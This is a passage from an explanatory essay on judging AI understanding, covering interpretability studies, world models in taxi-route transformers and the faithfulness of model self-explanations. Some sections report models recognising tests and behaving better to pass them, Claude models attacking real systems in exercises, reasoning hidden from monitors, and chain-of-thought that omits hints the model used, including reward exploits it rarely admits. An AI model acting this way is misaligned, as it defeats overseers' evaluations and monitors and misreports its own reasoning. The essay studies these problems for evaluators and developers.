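which returns to the same place every T numbers. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal arithmetic. On the circle with period 5, the number 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones and so rules out 9 and 19, and the circle with period 20 separates 14 from 4. Separate groups of neurons handle the different periods. If this account is correct, removing the two neurons for period 2 should make the model confuse neighbouring answers, such as February and March. When the researchers removed them, probability did shift to neighbouring answers.

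The researchers also swapped activations between tasks. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into any question about months should make the model answer February, and these swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, should make it answer 14. More than 60% of these swaps produced the predicted number, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

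These swaps also helped to locate errors. The model often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of the swaps from questions it had answered wrongly, the model had computed the right sum (30 in this example) but converted it into the wrong month. A developer who knows this can work on the conversion rather than the addition.

However, a company that wants to delegate scheduling to this model learns more from its accuracy on months, which was only 82% even for intervals of a year or less. The internal evidence only helps explain that figure. The mechanism's scope is also uncertain, because Feucht and colleagues studied one model and didn't test questions that count backwards, such as which month is four months before July. They were surprised that the model couldn't do modular arithmetic when asked explicitly, although converting 14 into February is the same operation.

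### Sound circuitry, depth and hold

Queloz and Beckmann use such cases to define understanding in AI models. They say a model understands what it is doing in a given case when the case correctly activates "sound circuitry" and that circuitry controls the output. Circuitry means any combination of representations, connections between them and more general procedures. It is sound to the extent that its states correspond to the parts of the subject that matter to the task, the correspondence is not accidental, and the circuitry uses it in a way that would reliably produce correct answers if the circuitry controlled the output.

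A model can contain sound circuitry and still answer badly. The prompt may not activate the circuitry, or the model may apply it to the wrong facts. One model of taxi routes, for example, has an accurate street map but sometimes loses track of its position. Other mechanisms may also override the circuitry. Researchers found a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content interfere with it, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. In another experiment, language models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed the reliable ones. Amplifying the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

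For this reason, Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry is. Hold is how reliably the circuitry activates when it should and controls the output. Two systems that each get 80% of cases right can differ in both. If one has a mediocre mechanism that always controls the answer, its understanding is shallow but has a firm hold. If the other has a nearly perfect mechanism that a bad heuristic overrides in one case out of five, its understanding is deep but has a weak hold.

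The first system probably needs more basic training, while further training on examples and feedback may be enough to fix the second. A company that could tell when the second system's good mechanism was in control could also delegate those cases to it and send the rest to a person. Knowing which mechanism was in control would not help with the first system.

The definition of soundness includes reliability across the intended scope, which an evaluator can't establish by tracing one answer. The evaluator would have to trace many varied cases, or combine a few traces with tests on new cases, so the definition doesn't remove the need for behavioural tests.

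### Two mistaken inferences

Queloz and Beckmann also name two fallacies that are easy to commit when interpreting internal evidence. In the localisation fallacy, a researcher finds that a model performs a task with a particular sound circuit, but that the circuit is idle in some other cases. The researcher concludes that no sound circuit produced the answers in those cases, and that the model didn't understand them. This follows only if the model has just one sound circuit for the task.

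A model may have several mechanisms for the same task. Queloz and Beckmann cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 study that repeatedly searched GPT-2 for a circuit, a small part of the network that could do a task alone, penalizing the reuse of connections each time. Twenty searches found multiple circuits with little overlap. Other researchers have suppressed components in GPT-2 that normally perform a function and found that backup components take over.

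The heuristic exclusion fallacy is concluding that an answer didn't come from understanding because a crude shortcut contributed to it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum at around 92, and another computes from the last digits that it ends in 5. Neither pathway could do the sum alone, but together they give 95. (When asked for its method, Claude describes carrying the one, as taught in schools.) Relying on a crude rule is usually a sign of poor understanding in a pupil, but in a language model the rule may be part of a combination that works.

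Both points seem right, but they make it hard to show that a model *doesn't* understand something. A researcher who finds no sound circuit may have missed one, and a shortcut she does find may be part of a reliable combination. Finding sound circuitry that controls the output is therefore much more informative than failing to find it.

Suppose a developer finds the circuit a model uses to plan changes to a pathogen, disables it, and reports that the model can no longer do the task. If the model has another way to do it, the ability may return under a different prompt or after a little more training. A regulator would therefore need evidence that the model fails even when people try hard to restore the ability.

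### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction depends on how researchers map an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A complex enough mapping can then determine the input from the activations and, in effect, run the algorithm itself, so the network only has to pass the input along.

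They confirmed this on a task of completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". With complex maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that can't do the task. A test that allows such maps would therefore pass many models that it should fail.

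If researchers only allow linear maps, like the matrix R, the proof no longer applies. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, so researchers who only allow linear maps may miss real structure. If they allow any map, they may find structure that isn't there, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a point in between.

The addition study is less vulnerable to this objection than most. Its maps were linear and used at most 16 directions. More importantly, probes that Feucht and colleagues trained on ordinary sums could steer answers about months. For "four months after March", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, so the model should answer July. Steering the sum to 6 should make it answer June, and steering of this kind shifted the answers towards the intended months. A map that had only memorized facts about ordinary sums shouldn't work on months.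 However, the researchers had to make the steered signals ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that these signals alone don't fully determine the answer.

An evaluator can also apply the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained model, the evaluator can't use the score to tell what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues found that a perfect match requires less complex maps as training progresses, so a match with a simple map may itself be evidence of learning.

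### From small models to large ones

GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models can memorize more of their training data and are far too complex to reverse-engineer completely.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that the small models show what this type of network can do, and that larger models, if anything, tend to generalize better. One proposed reason is that training is less likely to get stuck on a poor solution in a larger network. Another is that simple solutions make up a larger share of a larger network's possible solutions. Queloz and Beckmann add that an evaluator can find out how a model does one kind of task without explaining the whole model.

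This is a reasonable answer to the worry about memorization. But as Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge, it doesn't show that any particular frontier model uses sound circuitry for a given task. Researchers would have to investigate each model and task. Meanwhile, the leading research teams have become less ambitious. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving specific practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long hoped to understand neural networks fully.

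### Checking whether a model recognizes a test

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which is a practical problem because an evaluation is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way in deployment. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers ran their existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognizing the tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

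Anthropic's interpretability researchers had identified a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to recognizing that it was being evaluated. When they subtracted this direction during testing, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. If the scenarios were typical of real use, a company that expected no misbehaviour in 1,000 such situations would see about 80 cases.

The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the subtraction only partly removed the problem. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activations can have side effects, which might account for some of the increase. Researchers can check for such side effects by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour also rises. Despite this uncertainty, the experiment showed that the original 0% was no basis for releasing the model, which repeating the original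 tests would not have revealed.

Mistaking a real system for a simulated one can be just as harmful as the reverse. In the security exercises that Anthropic described in September 2026, Claude models made this mistake and attacked real systems. Lindsey cites these incidents as a reason for the team's new priorities, because investigating such incidents often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

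### What developers report in 2026

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. According to Queloz and Beckmann, many cards increasingly include internal evidence, such as representations that researchers found and changed, with predictable effects on the model's behaviour. Queloz and Beckmann expect that system cards may one day certify that sound circuitry governs a model's work on certain tasks. The 2026 results that Lindsey cites instead address how much of a model's reasoning an outside observer can see.

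The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model works out that it is being tested but doesn't write this down, a person who reads its reasoning won't notice. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly.

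Some newer tools try to translate activations into words. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers by averaging measurements from many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that works mostly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. They report that it more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting. These readouts are still a form of decoding, so researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses the concepts listed.

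Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving easier than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, and that Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. The team judges that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer can reasonably delay a release when one of these tools shows that a model is hiding something, but shouldn't approve a release because the tools found nothing. Likewise, a company that delegates work to a monitored model can stop the task when the monitor raises an alarm, but it still needs the checks it would have used without the monitor.

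## What follows when behaviour and internal evidence disagree?

Two research teams studied the same neural network, a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, and disagreed about whether it had learned the street map. One team judged the network by the routes it produced, and the other examined its activations. Either result alone could have misled someone deciding whether to let it drive.

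### The verdict from behaviour

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues used pickup and dropoff points from New York taxi records to build sequences, each giving an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "N", "NW" and "E". They trained one model on shortest routes and another on 91 million random walks through the streets. Neither model received a map, so each had to work out 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets from these sequences alone. The random-walk model's next move was almost always a legal turn, and 99% of its routes between new pairs of points were valid.

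Legal next moves are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

They therefore defined learning the map by whole routes. Let q be a taxi's situation (its current corner and its destination), and s any route that leads to it. The model has recovered the map if

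$$L^m(s) = L^W(q) \quad \text{for every } q \text{ and every } s \text{ leading to } q$$

where L^m(s) is the set of continuations the model accepts after s, and L^W(q) is the set that the real streets allow.

Two metrics follow from this definition. Suppose two taxis reach the same corner, one by going north and then east, the other by going east and then north. If they have the same destination, every route open to one is open to the other, so the model should allow the same continuations for both. The compression metric tests this by having the model generate 30 continuations after the first route. The pair passes only if the model gives every move in them a probability above 1% after the second route too. The distinction metric uses routes that lead to different situations and measures how well the model identifies continuations that are legal after one but not the other. The random-walk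 model scored 0.99 and 1.00 on the two versions of the distinction metric but 0.50 on compression.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the model's routes between 6,400 pairs of points. Whenever a route used a street that doesn't exist, their algorithm added the street that best fit the moves that followed. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and streets that would have to pass over others. For comparison, they added random errors to perfect routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, which suggested that the model's problem was worse than occasional slips.

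Finally, the researchers forced the taxi to take detours. When they replaced about three quarters of the random-walk model's moves with the legal turn it rated least likely, only 51% of its routes were valid. The shortest-path model was far more fragile. Random detours on 10% of moves cut its valid routes from 99% to 8%.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City" and that this made them fragile. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported to the public that the models gave near-perfect directions without an accurate internal map.

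### The verdict from inside

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk model and found an accurate map. At 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. In 89.2% of cases, they could also predict which intersection a given move would lead to, even for starting intersections they had left out when fitting the prediction.

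To check whether the model used this information, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. For example, a taxi one block south of its destination should go north. The researchers subtracted the representation of that intersection and added that of the intersection one block west of the destination. If the model relies on its represented position, it should now go east. In 200 such tests, the model made the predicted move 93% of the time. It never made that move without the edit, and made it 8% of the time with randomly chosen intersections.

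They also found a representation of the destination's direction, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%. The model's ability to make legal turns is therefore largely separate from its ability to reach a destination, and a test of one could miss a failure of the other.

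### Why a model with an accurate map makes illegal turns

The model stores most of its information about 4,516 intersections in 244 dimensions, so the intersections' representations overlap. This does little harm while the signal for the taxi's true position is strong. If that signal weakens or noise builds up, another intersection can become the most active, and the model may make a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations. The model can also recover by using its record of recent positions.

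Vafa and colleagues drew the map from rides much longer than those in training, with origins and destinations typically 32 moves apart rather than 9. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of these rides, and on 25.6% of rides with forced detours. On the long rides, 57.4% of illegal moves happened when the ride had already lasted at least 60 moves and the goal was still at least 20 moves away. Such positions made up only 5.4% of all positions on the long rides, and 0.1% on rides like those in training.

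Interventions support this diagnosis. When Beckmann and colleagues weakened the position signal and added noise during rides that were going well, the model made illegal moves. When they removed the noise just before an illegal move, its probability fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Adding the true position after every move raised the share of long rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on detour rides from 63.1% to 71.9%.

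The last figure means that more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so the diagnosis is incomplete. Overlap between intersections also explains less than the paper's abstract suggests. By the researchers' classification, 29% of illegal moves on the long rides occurred when the true signal was so weak that the strongest wrong intersection barely overlapped with the right one. In another 16%, a signal that promotes giving up the trip was active.

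The second study also changes what the compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, the model had placed both taxis at the correct shared corner. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The metric seems to have measured mainly how difficult the rest of the ride was. The impossible streets may also result from the model mistaking its position. If it makes a turn that would be legal at another corner, an algorithm that assumes the model is tracking its position correctly has to add a street that doesn't exist.

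The model still hasn't recovered the map by Vafa and colleagues' definition, because it accepts illegal routes. But the second study undermines their explanation that detours broke the model because its map was incoherent. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the model's understanding of the streets is deep but has a weak hold.

### Deciding whether to let it drive

An accurate internal map doesn't make this model safe to use, because a passenger on a long ride faces the same 8.5% risk of an illegal move whatever the activations contain. The model also imitates the random walks it was trained on, and on one set of trips its successful routes averaged 3.7 times the necessary length. The shortest-path model has a much worse map by the same internal measures, but it found the shortest route on 97% of ordinary trips. A company whose taxis never had to leave the planned route could reasonably prefer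 it.

However, a company that read only the first study might waste money teaching the random-walk model a map it already has. The failures are a reason to keep the model off certain rides and to work on how it tracks its position. If a person took over whenever a ride had lasted 60 moves with at least 20 to go, and nothing else changed, the share of long rides with an illegal move would fall from 8.5% to about 3.6%. The company could find this rule by sorting the failed rides by length and remaining distance, without looking inside the model.

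Internal evidence is more useful for choosing a repair. The position edit requires the true position, which a real car could get from satellite navigation. But an ordinary program with that position and a street map could block every illegal turn, which would be a better safeguard than editing activations.

Longer training also seems to help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on the same random walks, with six passes through the data instead of one. With random detours on 75% of moves, 85% of the ordinary small model's routes were valid, compared with 95% for a model also trained to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues found that the ordinary small model lost track of its position about a third as often as the original, although its internal map was no better. The improvement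 was therefore mostly in hold, and an evaluator who measured only the map would have missed it.

### The four combinations

The same reasoning applies to other systems. In the table, "behaviour" means performance under the intended conditions of use, and "internal evidence" means whether researchers found an accurate representation of the subject.

| Behaviour | Internal evidence | Example | Delegating a task | Restricting a dangerous ability |
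|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Othello model trained on synthetic games | Delegate within the tested scope | Restrict |
| Good | Poor | Network that draws a skull | Delegate under tested conditions; retest after any change | Restrict |
| Poor | Good | Random-walk taxi model on long rides | Exclude the failing conditions or repair the system, then retest | Assume that the ability may be recoverable |
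| Poor | Poor | Shortest-path taxi model with detours | Don't delegate; consider new training data | Keep testing; the ability may have gone undetected |

The Othello model scored 0.98 on compression, and at least 96% of its games remained valid when Vafa and colleagues forced it to make other moves. *Emergent World Representations*, the study that introduced the model, reports that the model's internal representation of the board can be used to control its output. These results are good evidence that the model can play legally, though the later inductive bias probe of an Othello transformer suggests the scope may be narrow.

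*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same image of a skull, one from an open-ended search and one from conventional training. In the conventional network, information that belongs together is split into disconnected pieces that interfere with one another. The image shows the network's output for every possible input, so this disorder can't cause errors in the current task, but it matters if someone wants to alter the image or train the network further. Kumar and colleagues suspect that similar disorder makes large models generalize worse, but they haven't shown this.

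Internal evidence may also be poor because the instrument is flawed. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a model that chose competently between two actions even though a probe didn't find the information the researchers were looking for. A follow-up found a flaw in the probe's design. A company therefore shouldn't reject a system with a strong, relevant track record because of one failed probe.

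When behaviour is poor but the internal evidence is good, the right repair depends on whether the model uses what it represents, because strengthening a representation may achieve little if the rest of the model isn't using it. The taxi model does use its map, but the language models tested in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) had trouble using theirs. The models received long random walks through a grid of unrelated words, and their activations came to reflect the grid's layout. They still struggled with tasks that required the layout, such as naming the word two steps below another. They did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so an inability to follow the rule doesn't fully explain the failure.

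Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a similar problem in an agent that moved through a small maze. In three examples, the agent correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose that direction anyway. An operator in those cases could not have relied on the agent's reports to predict its moves. Editing the agent's representations gave the researchers only limited control over where it moved.

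This combination also concerns regulators, because a dangerous ability could be as easy to restore as the taxi model's driving. In that case, adding one signal prevented about two thirds of the illegal long rides.

The shortest-path taxi model seems unable to handle detours and seems to lack an internal map. In tests by Beckmann and colleagues, it never reached its destination when detours were frequent, and only 12.7% of intersections met their 90% standard for decoding. However, the evidence about the map depends on the method used. In a separate experiment, a trained probe identified the model's position with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for their usual method, although edits based on the probe worked less well.

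*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different training objective raised this model's share of successful rides only from 69% to 73% when detours replaced 1% of moves. The random-walk model completed 99% of rides under similar conditions, which suggests that the training routes matter more than the objective.

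### A small model with a known map

The taxi model has about 1.5 billion parameters, and its world has a finite number of corners, each connected to fixed neighbours. The researchers knew the true map, so they knew what to look for and could score what they found. Even so, two of their tests for street knowledge disagreed. Between early and late training, one small model's score fell from 59% to 32% on the first test and rose from 72% to 83% on the second. Beckmann and colleagues trust the second test more, partly because the first gives the model artificial inputs, and the model's driving improved over the same period.

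Researchers may also look for the wrong structure. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes a Sudoku model that organizes the board by rows, columns and boxes, whereas a human analyst would expect it to organize the board cell by cell.

Medicine has no complete and agreed equivalent of the street map, so a hospital whose diagnostic model fails on some patients is unlikely to get such a precise account of the cause. It can still record which kinds of cases the model gets wrong and leave those to its doctors.

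## Are a system's explanations evidence that it understands?

A hospital that can't inspect a model's activations can still ask the model for explanations. If the model suggests that a patient has preeclampsia, the doctor might ask how preeclampsia affects eyesight. The reply is an explanation of the subject, which the doctor can check against a textbook. The doctor might also ask why the model suggested preeclampsia for this patient. That reply is a self-explanation, an account of what led the model to its answer. The doctor can use medical knowledge to judge whether this account is plausible, but not whether it is true.

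### Explaining a subject

Examiners learn a lot from asking a student to explain something because, as Queloz and Beckmann point out, people who can explain a task can usually also do it. Some language models have defined concepts correctly but misapplied them, so a model's explanation is weaker evidence that it can do the task. This may be because separate mechanisms support explaining and doing.

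Models can succeed at a task more often than they explain it correctly, or less often. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), language models tried to make programs run faster by adjusting the compiler (the software that turns code into machine instructions) and to find good settings for training a neural network. An explanation counted as correct if the mechanism it named matched the measurements. On the task where the models could observe little of what determined the result, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. On the task where they could observe a lot, their explanations were correct 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. The explanations were coherent on both tasks. Two tasks are too few to show that observability caused the reversal, and the confidence interval for the 61-point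 difference between the two gaps runs from 33 to 91. But even a 33-point difference would mean that neither ability reliably indicates the other.

A correct explanation shows that a model can produce the relevant information. If the model's job is to explain, as a tutor's is, the explanation is also a sample of its work. A correct explanation of preeclampsia is weaker evidence that the model will recognize the condition in an unusual patient.

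### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model can explain a subject correctly and still misdescribe its own method. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it combines a rough estimate, around 92, with a separately computed last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1. It probably learned this explanation from text in which people explain addition, but nobody had written down the method it developed in training.

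Anyone who believed the explanation would expect the wrong mistakes. A pupil who carries digits may forget to carry and answer 85, but she should get a sum like 32 + 41 right, because there is nothing to carry. Claude could get even that sum wrong if its estimate were off by more than five, because 73 would no longer be the nearest number ending in 3.

### Faithfulness and simulatability

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer. Researchers can seldom check this directly, because they have traced the workings of few models as closely as they traced how Claude does addition. Instead, they often measure simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the system's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the answer to the original input, from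 counterfactual simulation, in which the reader predicts the answer to a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is usually the more informative test, because many explanations reveal the original answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit of an explanation by comparing a reader's accuracy with and without it:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

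Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's short employment history as the reason. A reader then predicts the model's decisions on ten similar applications. She gets 7 right if she knows only the original decision and 9 right if she has also read the explanation. The explanation removed two of her three errors, so the normalized gain is (9 − 7)/(10 − 7), or about 0.67. A gain of 1 would mean that she predicted every decision correctly, and a gain of 0 would mean that the explanation didn't help. If the explanation misled her and she got only 6 right, the gain would be −0.33.

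The gain depends on how well the reader could predict the model without the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to follow its own stated rules. The training made the model more predictable even to observers who had not read the rules. Their accuracy rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which lowered the measured gain. In the loan example, if the reader had got 8 right without the explanation and still got 9 right with it, the gain would fall to 0.5, although the model would be no harder to predict. A lender should therefore look at the reader's accuracy with the explanation as well as the gain.

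A false explanation can also produce a high gain. Suppose the explanation cites short employment histories, but the model relies on postcodes, and most applicants with short histories live in the same few areas. The reader's predictions will still mostly be right. To expose the error, the evaluator has to include applicants from those areas who have held the same job for years.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

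Faithfulness is easier to test when the experimenter supplies one of the causes of a model's answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one option, such as a remark that an expert had chosen it. If a model switched to that option, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the study's main figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not evidence of faithfulness. When further training taught the models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

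Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

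DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The definition can change the rate considerably. Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.9% by one of Young's two scoring methods and 68.3% by the other. The first method accepted the reasoning as faithful if it contained a phrase such as "the professor believes", and referred only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The second asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. These rates can help to compare models scored in the same way, but a single rate is weak evidence of how often a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

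Users may also never read the part that mentions the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models referred to it in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its reasoning and never in its answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, and a keyword count can't distinguish suppression from brevity.

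*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes planted-hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and warning that a model may also mention a hint that had no influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases many steps and that its effect builds up mostly without being mentioned. The written steps might then be the real route to the answer, even though the hint helped to select them. That is a good reason not to call the reasoning invented. But a doctor would still need to know that a note in the file reading "probably gallstones" had swayed the model, because she might otherwise treat its diagnosis as an independent second opinion.

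Mayne and colleagues make a different objection, that stronger models increasingly ignore planted hints. A test that examines only cases where a hint worked will eventually have few cases to examine.

### Asking a model how to change its answer

A model can also explain an answer by describing a change to the case that would have changed its answer, such as "I would have approved the loan if the income had been £30,000." An evaluator can check this by giving the model the changed case in a new conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) ran this check on seven models and six sets of tasks. In one example, a Llama model correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22 (3.5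 pounds would have worked). When given the revised problem, it answered 26.

On the mathematics problems, the models' revisions produced the intended answer between 0% and 13% of the time. On short film reviews, where the model had to reverse a positive or negative verdict, six of the seven models succeeded at least 84% of the time. Neither result measures self-knowledge alone. The mathematics task required the models to answer without writing out their steps, so poor arithmetic could explain many failures. The film task is easy, because replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" would change almost any reader's verdict.

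*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), an earlier paper led by Mayne, found a trade-off between making revisions work and keeping them small. By default, models tend to make changes so large that they are bound to work. An applicant who is told that the lender would have approved her with an income of £1 million does not learn where the limit is. If the model instead gives the wrong limit, she may waste a year trying to reach it.

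Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found that the test has to take place in a new conversation. When the earlier exchange stayed visible, one Mistral model's success rate on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86%. That exchange showed which answer the researchers wanted, so the model's agreement was not evidence of how it would answer the problem without it.

Larger models seem to do better, at least up to a point. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from two older families, ranging from about 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters. The share of revisions that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The share can't exceed 100%, so that trend can't continue for long. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading companies'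 models, and Young found almost none in the planted-hint tests.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to identify the key evidence before revising the text. This made the revisions smaller and a closer match to the passages people had marked as important, but the revisions changed the model's answer less often. The explanations therefore looked more like a person's but described the model less accurately.

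### Evidence that self-explanations are informative

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. Five other language models then predicted the tested models' answers on 7,000 related cases, with and without seeing the explanation. Most of these cases came from real records, which avoids the strange inputs that artificial edits can create, and differed from the original in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure.

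Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with a normalized gain of 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 more correct predictions per hundred. The conclusion also held when the predictors read the model's written reasoning instead of the explanation it gave to users.

To test whether this reflected self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. Models therefore seem to have a real but small advantage in explaining themselves. About nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanations came from a model with no access to the first one's internal workings, presumably because it could work out which criteria a competent system would use. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also found that a model trained to explain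 itself described its own behaviour better than an outside model trained to explain it.

Some explanations were much worse than average. Between about 6% and 9% of the leading models' explanations, and 15% of the smallest model's, were so misleading that all five predictors got the related case wrong. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Gains were only 6.0% on such moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes cases. Some errors were unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question the same way, but this inconsistency explained less than half of the shortfall in the two models for which the researchers measured it.

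### People gain less than language models do

Language models made all the predictions in Mayne and colleagues' study. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with both language models and people. The 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, before and after reading its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 0.05. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the question again. The language models gained between 15 and 32 percentage points on average, although they judged a larger set of questions.

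Participants did best when the explanation included a criterion they could apply to the new question, and worse when it included a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred from this that the model would describe police work as dangerous, and so abandoned a correct prediction.

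GPT-4 is an old model and the study was small. Even so, a company that wants its staff to anticipate a system's decisions shouldn't assume that a gain measured with language models will carry over to people.

### Explanations and reliance

Most users need to judge whether a system's present answer is right, which is a different task from predicting its next one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, most of which they couldn't solve themselves. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. There were five groups of about 25 people, each given a different kind of explanation. The share of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from the study's other figures.

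| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and a case for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
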